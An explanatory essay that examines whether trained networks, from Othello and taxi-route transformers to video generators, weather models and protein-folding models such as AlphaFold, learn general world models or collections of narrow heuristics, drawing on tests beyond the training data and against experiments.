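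Suppose the walker on a line of five positions stays in place when a step would take it off the end. A shortcut for working out its position is to find the last moment when it was at either end and count from there. In "R R L L L R R", the walker was last at an end after the fifth step, when it was at position 1. It then took two steps right, so it is now at 3. A transformer can do this in two layers for a line of any length. In networks trained on the task, Liu and colleagues found components that detected when the walker was at an end, as this method requires, though they don't claim that the networks follow it exactly.

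They trained shallow transformers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 items. The best networks were more than 99 percent accurate on new sequences of the same kind, but less accurate on unusual ones. One task was to say whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. This only requires keeping track of a single yes or no, which changes with each 1. The networks seem instead to count all the 1s and then look up whether the count is odd. A random sequence of 100 zeros and ones contains more than 65 ones only about once in a thousand, so the training data included few high counts. Accuracy fell as 1s became more common in the test sequences, and also when the sequences were longer.

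LSTMs, which carry a running summary from item to item, made no such errors. Neither did transformers that Liu and colleagues gave a built-in bias toward recent items and trained to write out each state before working out the next. The counting method is valid, but it depends on a count that has no upper limit and that the task doesn't need.

### Four possible markers

Description length comes closest to what people mean when they contrast a model with a collection of heuristics. But counting the rules isn't enough, because a long list of rules may follow from a short one. The 1,036 Othello patterns all come from one rule, and the same rule gives 2,256 patterns on a ten-by-ten board. The fair measure is the length of the shortest description that generates everything the network does, including its mistakes. The circular adder has a very short description. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023)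 gives formulas for the weights of an even simpler network.

The Othello network is harder to judge. The A4 rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, which counts against a short description. But a follow-up, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, describes the flipping of discs with a family of rules, each defined by a square, a direction and a number of discs. Neither study measured how many of the network's rules fit this template. If most do, the network contains one short rule, repeated for every place where it applies, but if each rule has its own exceptions, the network has no short description.

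Another possible marker is where errors fall, since a network that relies on rules with limited ranges might make mistakes near the edges of those ranges. The arithmetic study gives little support for this, because the errors it examined came from weak support rather than missing rules. In the taxi model, an error can look like the result of a missing rule but have a different cause. Beckmann and colleagues found that the model trained on random walks stores its 4,516 intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its activations. When the signal for the taxi's position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger. Intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions, so a small mix-up usually does no harm. The model makes an illegal move when the correct signal gets so weak that a very different intersection takes over, or when several wrong ones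 interfere.

Editing a network's internal state gives a more direct test. If the network keeps one record of the state, changing that record should change every output that depends on it. The Othello network passes this test. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports that even simple edits to its internal board work almost perfectly. Beckmann and colleagues moved the taxi model's internal position to another intersection one move from the destination. The model then chose the correct move from the new position in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with 8 percent for random edits.

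The researcher has to know which outputs depend on which variables. The taxi model represents the direction of its destination separately from its position. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the representation of direction, the taxi's moves stayed legal, but it seldom reached distant destinations. The test also doesn't show how the network computes the state. The later layers of the Othello network use its internal board, but the network may fill in that board with hundreds of local rules.

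The last marker is how performance falls as cases get longer or rarer. A sharp fall shows that the network hasn't learned a method that works everywhere, but it doesn't show that the network has only a patchwork of heuristics. The taxi model had a good map, yet it failed mostly at points where a ride had already lasted at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such points made up 0.1 percent of ordinary rides and 5.4 percent of the rides in the test. The counting networks also failed on rare cases, even though they were following a method that is exact in principle.

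Of the four tests, the edit gives the best evidence that a network uses a state, and description length gives the best evidence that it has found a general rule, but a network can pass either of these tests and fail the other.

### Kind or degree

Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, argues that a patchwork of heuristics is not a world model. She asks that a world model be causal and abstract, and that it give answers without too much work. She and some collaborators had tried to disprove the finding that a linear probe can read the Othello board, and she was impressed when they failed. But she thinks that if the student researchers are right about the rules the network uses, it is more like Ptolemy's astronomy, with its circles upon circles, than like an orrery, a clockwork model of the planets. The rules give mostly accurate predictions, but they are specific to one board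 and would be hard to adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

The larger board is a good test of abstraction, but the network has no tokens for the 36 extra squares, so it would fail at first whatever it had learned. A fairer test would be to train it further on the larger board and see whether it needs far fewer games than a new network does.

Quanta Magazine takes the same side, and compares language models to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. Its main example is the taxi model, which it describes as a "corner-by-corner patchwork of conflicting best guesses". Beckmann and colleagues dispute that reading, but the network they took apart is not quite the one Quanta describes. Theirs was trained on random walks, and detours caused it serious trouble only when they were very frequent. The models that collapsed after a few detours were trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and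 colleagues found only a poor map in those, so "patchwork" may be a fair description of them.

However, a large enough set of rules can produce the board state itself. If the network's internal board is correct in every square and its later layers use that board, the network has a world model in Li and colleagues' sense, regardless of how it computed the squares. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven quite different language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. This is easier to explain if the models all represented the same board than if each had learned its own set of heuristics.

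In some problems, the correct rules are local. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined a transformer trained on Sudoku, where each digit may appear only once in every row, column and box. Some of its components attend to a single row, column or box, or to a group of three. They lower the scores of digits that are already there and raise the scores of missing ones. The rules of Sudoku consist entirely of narrow checks like these, so there is no deeper law to learn.

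In *The Dappled World* (1999), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that science is more of a patchwork than it appears. She holds that even the laws of physics are known to be true only in fairly special arrangements, such as laboratory equipment or the solar system, where little interferes with the causes they describe. Her example, taken from Otto Neurath, is a banknote blown about a city square by the wind. Newton's second law tells us how the note will move if we know the force on it, but she doubts that physics has a model that supplies the force. Many physicists would reply that the laws still apply to the banknote and the calculation is just too hard. But if Cartwright is right, we can't dismiss a network merely because it uses different models for different situations.

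Even if her argument is right, a theory can be better than a collection of rules. Newton's law may hold only under certain conditions, but within them it covers any mass and any distance, including combinations that nobody has observed, while the A4 neuron covers only four squares. A physicist can also often say in advance where a model will stop working, as with the pendulum in water, but no one can tell from a list of neurons alone where its rules will stop working.

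So the difference seems to be one of degree. Networks vary both in how much of their behaviour depends on a shared state and in how many cases a single rule covers. The gravity test mostly measures the second, since a model can track every planet's position and velocity without having a single rule for how planets move around all stars.

Mitchell suspects that people form abstract models partly because limited working memory, limited energy and changing surroundings force them to. She suggests that machines may need similar constraints. The network that learned to add on a circle offers some support for this, because it stopped relying on memorised answers only when training penalised large parameters. The Othello network had 25 million parameters, more than enough to store 1,036 patterns, so it was under much less pressure to learn the rule behind them.

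## Testing beyond the training data: video and weather models

Outsiders usually can't look inside a commercial network to find out whether it relies on narrow rules or a general law, but they can test it on cases its training data didn't cover. The conclusions they can draw depend on how those cases differ from the training data.

Suppose a model has learned from films of balls thrown at 45 degrees over level ground, at speeds from 5 to 15 metres per second. Without air resistance, a ball thrown at speed v lands at a distance of

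R = v²/g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared on Earth. One kind of novelty is a value outside the trained range, such as a throw at 20 metres per second. The law gives 40.8 metres. A model that copied the fastest throw it had seen would give 22.9 metres, and one that matched the law up to 15 metres per second and then continued in a straight line would give 38.2. The right answer is therefore good evidence that the model has the right formula, at least up to that speed. A wrong answer shows that it doesn't apply the law there, though it may still compute something equivalent to the law at familiar speeds.

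Another kind of test uses a new combination of familiar parts. If all the fast balls in the training films were blue and all the slow ones red, a fast red ball would be a new combination. A model that predicts its motion correctly treats speed and colour separately, which is consistent with the law, but a good set of local rules could do that too. Failure here is stronger evidence that the model hasn't learned the law than failure at 20 metres per second, because both the speed and the colour appeared often in the training films.

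The third kind is a change in the law, or in a condition that stayed constant during training. On the Moon, where g is 1.62, a throw at 10 metres per second goes 61.7 metres instead of 10.2. A model can't be expected to know this unless its input reveals the change, but three frames are enough. If the ball's heights at equal intervals Δt are y₁, y₂ and y₃, then

g = −(y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / Δt²

If a model receives these frames and still makes the ball fall as it would on Earth, it has treated g as a fixed number. A model that adjusts the fall to match them would meet Woodward's requirement that an explanation cover altered systems, such as the doubled star.

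### Balls that change speed

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested the first two kinds of novelty in a simulated world with known laws (*How Far is Video Generation from World Model*). They trained video generators from scratch on clips of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball falling in an arc. Each generator then received the first three frames of a new clip and produced the rest. A separate program located the balls in the generated frames and compared their speeds with the correct ones.

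On familiar speeds and sizes, the results were almost perfect. For the ball at constant speed, a generator with 310 million parameters, trained on three million clips, had an average error of 0.012. The measuring program alone had an error of 0.010 on correct video. For speeds and sizes outside the trained range, the same generator's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. A smaller generator's error was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million. To follow the law of inertia in this test, the generator only had to keep the ball moving at the speed it had in the first three frames.

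A case can be missing from the training data and still lie inside the trained range. Kang and colleagues trained video generators on slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4), but none in between. In the generated videos, balls that started at a middle speed tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the trained ranges. When the gap was narrower, the generators mostly got the middle speeds right. In collisions, they did well on missing pairs of speeds that were surrounded by trained pairs, and badly on pairs outside the trained range.

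The video models did better on new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues tested this with scenes in which several objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other object types, which gives 70 combinations, and they kept ten for testing. People then judged whether the generated videos were physically plausible.

| Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
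|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the amount of video. That is plausible, but this experiment can't separate the effects of the two, because each added combination also added 100,000 clips.

The generators also showed signs of copying similar training examples. One had trained on fast balls moving left and right. When given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction, probably because it treated fast balls moving left as the closest match. Another had trained only on red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 tests, it turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls. It had matched each new object to the training examples by colour and changed the shape to fit.

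By comparing properties two at a time in this way, Kang and colleagues found that colour guides the match most strongly, followed by size, speed and shape. Colour easily beat speed, and every other property beat shape, but size's rank relative to colour and speed is less clear. According to the project page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, the changes in size were slight, and the generators handled most new combinations of size with colour or speed correctly.

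The same page describes an attempt to reduce errors by supplying the initial positions and speeds as numbers or in words. Outside the trained range, the numbers made the errors slightly worse and the words made them much worse. Some errors on other tasks arose because a difference of one pixel can decide whether a ball fits through a gap.

Kang and colleagues first posted these results in November 2024, and they trained their generators only on videos of simple shapes. The experiment is good evidence that millions of examples aren't enough for a standard design to learn even the law of inertia. It is much weaker evidence about a commercial generator trained on a far wider range of film.

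### Video generators in 2025 and 2026

Researchers testing commercial video generators can rarely sort cases by how they differ from the training data, because the companies don't publish that data. Most instead check whether the generated motion is physically correct. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) presents Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. A generator receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that clip, and has to produce the next five seconds. In one experiment, a rubber duck in the middle of a row of dominoes should stop the dominoes beyond it from falling.

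The score depends partly on how well the generated motion overlaps with the real motion:

overlap = area where both videos move / area where either video moves

If the real and generated motion each cover 100 small patches of the picture and share 50 of them, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. Two real films of the same experiment don't match perfectly, so the benchmark defines 100 percent as the level of agreement between them. The best generator in early 2025 scored 29.5 percent, and generators that produced more realistic images did not do better on the physics.

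Scores in 2026 are not obviously higher, and an audit of the benchmark shows that they can be unreliable. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear or incorrect prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. They corrected these faults, changed the scoring formula and tested six generators, which scored between 25 and 35 out of 100. Rewriting the prompts raised the score of OpenAI's Sora 2 from 15.7 to 26.5, largely because the model moved the camera less. In October 2025, Sora 2 had scored 40.6 with the original prompts, though in only one run. A score for a model that runs on a company's servers may therefore be out of date within months, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

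A comparison with one real film also penalises a generated video that takes a different but equally possible course. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this by comparing two objects in the same video. Two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps should reach the bottom together, whatever the scale of the scene or the speed of the film. For two quantities F₁ and F₂ that should be equal, the score is

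S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

A difference of about 10 percent gives a score of 0.95. For phenomena where Thozhiyoor and colleagues could check only which object went further, they counted how often the order was right. None of the six generators, which included Google's Veo 3.1, scored above 0.42 overall, although all scored about 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. Larger versions of the same generator did no better. The overall scores overstate how well the generators did, because the researchers had already discarded videos in which the basic motion was wrong, such as a dropped object that didn't fall.

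Falling, sliding and swinging are common motions, so these failures probably don't come from a lack of similar training footage. They fit the conclusion of the survey *World Models* that video generators learn regularities that accompany physical behaviour but do not treat physical laws as constraints.

Similarity to a real film can also be a misleading measure of how accurately a video generator reproduces motion. *RigidBench* (2026) compared eight generators on the motion of solid objects. The two versions of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 followed the objects' true paths most closely, but their pictures were the least similar to the reference films.

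Some events have more than one correct continuation. *CaliBench* (2026) includes a Galton board, on which a ball bounces through rows of pegs into one of several bins. Researchers generate 32 videos of each of nine scenes and compare the spread of outcomes with the true probabilities. A video generator can fail before that comparison, as Veo 3.1 did when it turned one ball into several.

### Asking for a different gravity

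In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested three small open video generators under changed physical conditions. For example, they supplied a picture of a ball and a prompt that placed it on the Moon or on Jupiter, then measured the gravity in the resulting video from the curve of the ball's path. The requested gravity ranged from 1.6 to 25 metres per second squared, and they counted 5 to 15 as familiar.

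They had two explanations in mind for a failure outside that range. A generator might stop at the nearest familiar value, as Kang and colleagues' copying account implies, so a request for 25 would produce 15. Or it might drift back towards one default value:

result = α · request + (1 − α) · default

With a default of 9.8 and α = 0.2, a request for 25 would produce 12.8.

Neither explanation fitted. In two of the three generators, the result depended mostly on the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. A given seed consistently produced the same wrong value of gravity, whatever the prompt asked for, and a different seed produced a different wrong value. Averaging over many seeds would have hidden this pattern. The measurements seem sound, since the same procedure recovered the correct values almost exactly from simulated video.

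The requests had no measurable effect even within the familiar range, so extrapolation wasn't the problem. These generators may produce a smooth, believable fall, but a user can't set its strength by asking. Khanbayov and Kurban concede that their plain test scenes look very different from the video these models train on, so part of the failure may come from the unfamiliar images rather than the physics.

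### Storms stronger than any in the record

Weather models suit this kind of test better because researchers know what data the models trained on and can retrain them without some of it. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, and predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) used this advantage to test whether a model can infer how strong storms behave from weaker ones. A "gray swan" is a possible event so rare that the training data contain no example. The researchers trained one version of a model called FourCastNet on all the data and another without any tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. The two versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones could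 not forecast Category 5 storms accurately and made them too weak.

They also trained versions that lacked strong cyclones in only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions kept some ability to forecast Category 5 storms in that region, evidently because they had learned from strong storms in other oceans. Their training data included storms of that strength and storms in that region, but not the two together, whereas the version trained without any strong cyclones had no examples of that strength. As with the simulated balls, a new combination of familiar features was easier to predict than an unfamiliar feature.

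In a later study of the record rain in Dubai in 2024, Sun and others call this kind of transfer "translocation". The rain had no precedent in the region, but a global model can learn from similar storms elsewhere. Translocation is useful to forecasters, who mostly care about events that are new to one place. It doesn't help with events stronger than anything in the global record.

Other comparisons had similar results, including *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026). AI models can have trouble with rare storm paths as well as rare storm strengths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an AI model from China, predicted the paths of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models did, but did worse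 on storms that turned suddenly.

Newer models do better on real cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic forecasting models (GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN) on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models had a larger advantage over the leading European physics-based system near cyclones than globally. This is a real improvement in forecasting, but it doesn't answer Sun and colleagues' question, because nobody had removed the strong storms from these models' training data.

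The same study also tested the operational models, which developers had fine-tuned on a second dataset, taken from the European system. The strengths of the cyclones these models predicted still followed the pattern in ERA5, but the relation between wind and pressure matched the second dataset once the researchers allowed for the difference in strengths. A model can apparently learn from new data how two quantities are related while its predictions stay within the range of values it learned earlier.

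### Disturbing the model's atmosphere

Researchers can also change the model's atmosphere and check whether it responds as the real one would. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from the average atmosphere of a season, x̄, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. The model would normally change this average state by itself, so they subtracted that change at every step:

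x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, N is one step of the model and f is a steady outside influence, such as heating. Without a disturbance, the atmosphere stays at x̄, so any change must come from the disturbance.

In one experiment, the researchers lowered the air pressure high above the North Pacific but left the wind as it was. Real air would begin to flow towards the low pressure, and the Earth's rotation would then turn the flow until it ran around the low instead of into it. After one hour, the wind the model added blew inwards at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it had reached about 10 and begun to turn clockwise, and by six hours it ran nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure. It turned at roughly the right pace for that latitude. At the equator, where the effect of rotation vanishes, the wind turned more slowly. The training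 data probably contained very few starting states like this one, because real winds away from the tropics are usually close to balance already.

The other experiments also gave the right kind of response. Weak heating in the tropics set off waves that spread towards higher latitudes, and a disturbance in the winter jet stream grew into realistic storms. A small area of low pressure in the tropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane if it was more than about 5 hectopascals deep (normal air pressure is about 1,013) and faded if it was shallower. When Hakim and Masanam removed all the moisture from the air, no hurricane formed. The effects of a local disturbance spread outwards at realistic speeds, although they had expected it to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training rules this out.

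Hakim and Masanam conclude that the model has encoded realistic physics. The way disturbances spread supports their conclusion, though they checked the responses against theory and earlier studies and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model. The dry-hurricane experiment is weaker evidence. Real hurricanes need moisture because condensing vapour releases the heat that drives them, but a model could produce the same result if it had only learned that hurricanes and dry air don't occur together.

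The butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, because a tiny difference between two starting states of the real atmosphere grows very fast at first. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) found that the AI model it tested failed to reproduce this rapid growth. Taken at face value, the model's behaviour would imply that weather is predictable without limit. When the starting differences were as large as present-day measurement errors, the model behaved much more like physics-based models. Researchers still disagree about how much this failure matters, and *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether such behaviour is a feature or a bug of accurate models.

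Some scientists already use these models to create weather that nobody has observed. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to its starting conditions that would make it turn west and strike the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They found some, and the resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Emergency planners could use such examples, but only if the model is right about storms outside its training data. The search also makes the results harder to trust, because it looks for any change that produces the desired storm and could find one that works only because of an error in the model.

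### Where the training data end

To test a model out of distribution, researchers need to know what its training data includes and what it leaves out. Kang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues knew this because they controlled the training data. Motamed and colleagues say that a model can't predict what happens with the dominoes and the duck by reproducing patterns from its training, but nobody outside the companies that trained the models can check whether the training videos include dominoes that stop at an obstacle.

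Overlap between the test and the training data can also be hard to recognise. Playing a film of a falling ball at 1/k of its normal speed divides the apparent gravity by k², so at about two-fifths of normal speed the ball falls almost exactly as it would on the Moon. A video generator that passed a test of lunar gravity might therefore have learned the motion from slow-motion sports footage. Dubai's rain was a naturally occurring example of overlap, since such rain was new for Dubai but had fallen elsewhere in the world. The safest test is to remove every example of a class of events from the training data and retrain the model, but this is expensive and rarely possible for a commercial model.

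Failures need checking too, because a network may have learned how objects move and still encode an unfamiliar input incorrectly. This could happen with the plain scenes in *PhysWeep*, or with any input whose token values rarely occurred in training. One precaution is to check that the model encodes the new input correctly before testing its predictions. For example, a probe could test whether the model's activations contain the right speed for an unusually fast ball.

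Even a correct law can fail in conditions far enough from those it was made for, as the pendulum equation does in water. Newton's mechanics would not meet the standard set by Kang and colleagues, who write that a model with true physical laws should give reasonable predictions "under any circumstances". Newton's formula for momentum, mass times velocity, gives a value 0.5 percent too low at a tenth of the speed of light and 56 percent too low at nine-tenths. A test at the higher speed would fail both Newton's mechanics and a curve merely fitted to slow-moving objects, so it would not distinguish between them.

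A more useful test is how far beyond its training data a model stays accurate, within the conditions where physicists know the law holds. Newton's law of gravity passed such a test when astronomers used it to predict Neptune's position. Kang and colleagues' video generators could not keep a ball moving in a straight line at a constant speed when that speed was outside their training range.

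## Testing against experiments: models of proteins and cells

Simulated planets and balls follow laws that the researchers wrote down. Nobody can write down the full law of a protein or a cell, but biologists can swap one building block of a protein for another, or switch off a gene, and compare the measured result with a model's prediction. A model that has only learned what usually occurs together may fail after such a change, but one that has found the mechanism should stay accurate, as Woodward requires of an explanation.

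### Reading a protein's shape from its relatives

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and each link in the chain is called a residue. In 1973 Christian Anfinsen proposed that the order of the residues determines the shape the chain folds into, because the chain settles into the shape with the lowest energy (Chemistry World, *The algorithm may have learnt about energy landscapes*).

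AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts these shapes with an accuracy that often approaches that of laboratory measurements. But it uses information that isn't in the protein itself. A program first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a multiple sequence alignment. Suppose that residues 20 and 85 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes residue 20 bulkier, natural selection may favour a second mutation that makes residue 85 smaller. Across many related proteins, the two residues then tend to change together, which is a sign that they are close to each other.

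A model could therefore work out shapes from the history of evolution without learning anything about folding. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that AlphaFold 2 has also learned something like an energy function, which scores how well a sequence suits a shape. There are too many possible shapes to score them all, so on their account AlphaFold uses the alignment to find a shape close to the best one, then uses the score to improve it.

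To test this, they gave AlphaFold a sequence and a candidate shape, called a decoy, but no alignment. AlphaFold then output a shape of its own and two estimates of how accurate that shape was. They scored the decoy as

score = pLDDT × pTM × TM(decoy, output)

Here pLDDT and pTM are AlphaFold's estimates of its local and overall accuracy, and TM measures how closely two shapes match, where 1 is a perfect match. The last factor lowers the score if AlphaFold's output moved away from the decoy. Roney and Ovchinnikov scored thousands of decoys for each of 133 proteins, and compared AlphaFold with DeepAccNet, a network designed to judge such shapes, and with the hand-designed energy function of the program Rosetta.

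| Method | Rank correlation with the decoys' true quality | TM-score of the top-ranked decoy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, no alignment | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta | 0.760 | 0.901 |

AlphaFold's predictions for these proteins had an average TM-score of only 0.408 when it was given neither an alignment nor a decoy, so it could recognise a good shape that it could not predict by itself. It also beat every ranking method entered in CASP14, a 2020 competition on new proteins, so it is unlikely to have simply memorised the answers.

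Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely to mean a function that has its best value near the true shape and broadly tracks how likely a sequence is to adopt a given shape. It need not be the physical energy. The score depends on the sequence in a sensible way. When they fixed a shape and searched for a sequence that suited it, 29.1 percent of the residues matched the natural protein, about as many as with energy-based design methods. But all the rankings concerned natural sequences. If AlphaFold has a good stand-in for energy, its predictions should also change in the right way when someone alters the sequence.

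### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Newer models, including AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of a protein together with a smaller molecule, called a ligand, attached to it. Most drugs are ligands, so chemists are very interested in these "co-folding" models. On a standard benchmark where the binding site is given, AlphaFold 3 places more than 93 percent of ligands within 2 ångströms of the measured position (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). AutoDock Vina, a traditional physics-based program, places about 60 percent within that distance.

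Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, checked whether such accuracy depends on the forces that hold a ligand in place. They took CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged residues in the binding site help to anchor it. Masters and colleagues altered all 11 residues whose side chains touch it, in three different ways:

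- They replaced each residue with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that grip the ATP.
- They replaced each residue with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, so that the site fills up.
- They replaced each residue with one very unlike it in size and polarity, such as a large water-repelling residue for a small polar one.

They then ran four models (AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) on the altered sequences. With glycine, all four put the ATP in essentially the original position. With phenylalanine, two still placed it entirely inside the filled site, and the other two shifted it but kept it nearby. With dissimilar residues, the models still placed it in the original site. Atoms overlapped in several predictions, which is physically impossible.

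CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1 with an inhibitor, which was not. RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even on the unaltered protein, but the other three again hardly moved the ligand. Finally, they altered the binding sites of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Whichever alteration they used, more than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed where they were. Confidence scores were little help in spotting the errors. Among complexes with a score above 80, between 42 and 52 percent still had the ligand in its original position, compared with 78 percent before the alterations.

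Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory. Masters and colleagues instead ran physics-based simulations to estimate how often each ligand would stay bound:

| System | Share of the time bound in simulation |
|---|---|
| CDK2 with ATP, unaltered | 61% |
| CDK2, glycine | 42% |
| CDK2, phenylalanine | 0% |
| CDK2, dissimilar residues | 0% |
| Glucose and its enzyme, unaltered | 91% |
| Glucose with one methyl group added | 81% |
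| Glucose with two methyl groups added | 6% |

By this standard the glycine result isn't much of a failure, since ATP would still bind fairly often. The other two alterations are better evidence of failure. The simulations also cast doubt on one of Chai-1's apparent successes. When Masters and colleagues attached one methyl group to glucose, which should weaken its binding, Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the site, and they describe this as the expected response. But in their own simulation the glucose stayed in the site 81 percent of the time, so the three models that hardly moved it were probably more accurate. With two or more methyl groups, the simulation agrees better with Chai-1.

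Some changes did affect the models' predictions. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative end with positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the molecule out of the site. The other two models' predictions barely changed.

A co-folding model also has to put the ligand somewhere, even if the ligand wouldn't bind. This can explain a wrong position, but not high confidence or overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues also suggest that the prediction changes little because most of the model's input stays the same. After a change to 11 residues, the database search will very likely find the same related proteins as before, all with intact binding sites.

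The use of an alignment may help to reconcile the results for altered sites with the energy argument. Roney and Ovchinnikov removed the alignment, so AlphaFold 2 had to score the decoy from the sequence alone. When an alignment is available, the few residues that differ can have little effect on a model's prediction. The two studies also used different versions of AlphaFold, so this explanation needs a direct test.

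### Mutations with known results

Some later studies avoid relying on a simulation by comparing models' predictions with the measured effects of mutations. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares the changes in shape that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 predict with measured changes. Both models had limited accuracy, especially for mutations that strongly disrupt the protein, where understanding the physics would matter most.

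In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) mutated 200 proteins much more heavily. They chose substitutions meant to do as much damage as possible and compared AlphaFold 3's prediction for each mutant with its prediction for the original. Even with 40 percent of the residues changed, the predictions for single-chain proteins on average kept the same overall fold. The model's confidence scores were still high on average when 20 percent had changed.

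Most of those mutants have no measured structure, so we can't be sure how wrong the predictions are. Stronger evidence comes from 15 "fold-switching" proteins. Earlier experiments had shown that particular mutations change the shape of these proteins. Feldman and colleagues changed those same residues, and AlphaFold 3 mostly kept predicting the original shape.

The researchers suspect that AlphaFold 3 relies on memorised structures, but it was just as insensitive for proteins with no close relative in its training set as for those with one. It can't have memorised the proteins without a close relative, though it may have matched them to a familiar type of fold. In *AlphaInterp* (Feldman and Skolnick, 2026), two of the same researchers ran AlphaFold 3 on 400 proteins with and without alignments. The average TM-score was 0.94 with alignments and 0.54 without them, and a few very distant relatives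 were enough to stabilise the model's internal representations. Feldman and Skolnick compare the model to an advanced system for recognising folds.

Proteins move between several shapes. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) introduces a way to sample the full range of shapes that Boltz-2 can generate, including rare ones. The changes of shape were physically reasonable, but the model favoured states close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim concludes that the model has both learned some physics and memorised training data. Memorisation could also affect the search for drugs. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* reports that Boltz-2 was better at identifying binding molecules when they resembled compounds in a database that supplied much of its training data.

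### Contact patterns or folding physics

Protein language models seem at first to avoid the problem of alignments, because they train on single sequences, learning to predict residues that have been hidden. Biohub (2026), a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, hopes that training its ESM models on the sequences of all life will teach them the rules by which proteins fold and interact. It announced its latest release as "a world model of protein biology".

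*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) examined ESM-2, an earlier model in that family. Ovchinnikov, who had co-written the AlphaFold energy argument, was also a co-author of this paper. Other researchers had already found that ESM-2 predicts a protein's structure better when its training set contains more related sequences, which a model that computed folding from physics would not need.

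Zhang and colleagues first looked at 18 shortened proteins, each missing part of a region that normally folds. One is a form of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, without two of its helices. ESMFold, which predicts shapes from ESM-2's representations, predicted that the rest of the protein would have almost the same shape as in the full version, within 0.81 ångströms. That shape would expose water-repelling residues that the helices normally cover, so the real chain would probably unfold or fold differently. AlphaFold 2 made the same error, which also counts against a strong reading of the energy argument. But Zhang and colleagues had no laboratory measurements of these shortened proteins.

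They then asked what ESM-2 stores. To find out which residues it links, they changed each residue to every possible amino acid and recorded how the predictions at all other positions changed:

J(i, a) = f(sequence with residue i changed to a) − f(original sequence)

where f gives the model's scores for every amino acid at every position. Strong links should mark residues that touch. A standard statistical method gets comparable links from an alignment, by measuring which residues change together. The top-ranked links from ESM-2 were real contacts 80 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the alignment method, and in larger models the two sets of links resembled each other more closely. So ESM-2 appears to hold in its parameters much of the information that AlphaFold gets from an alignment.

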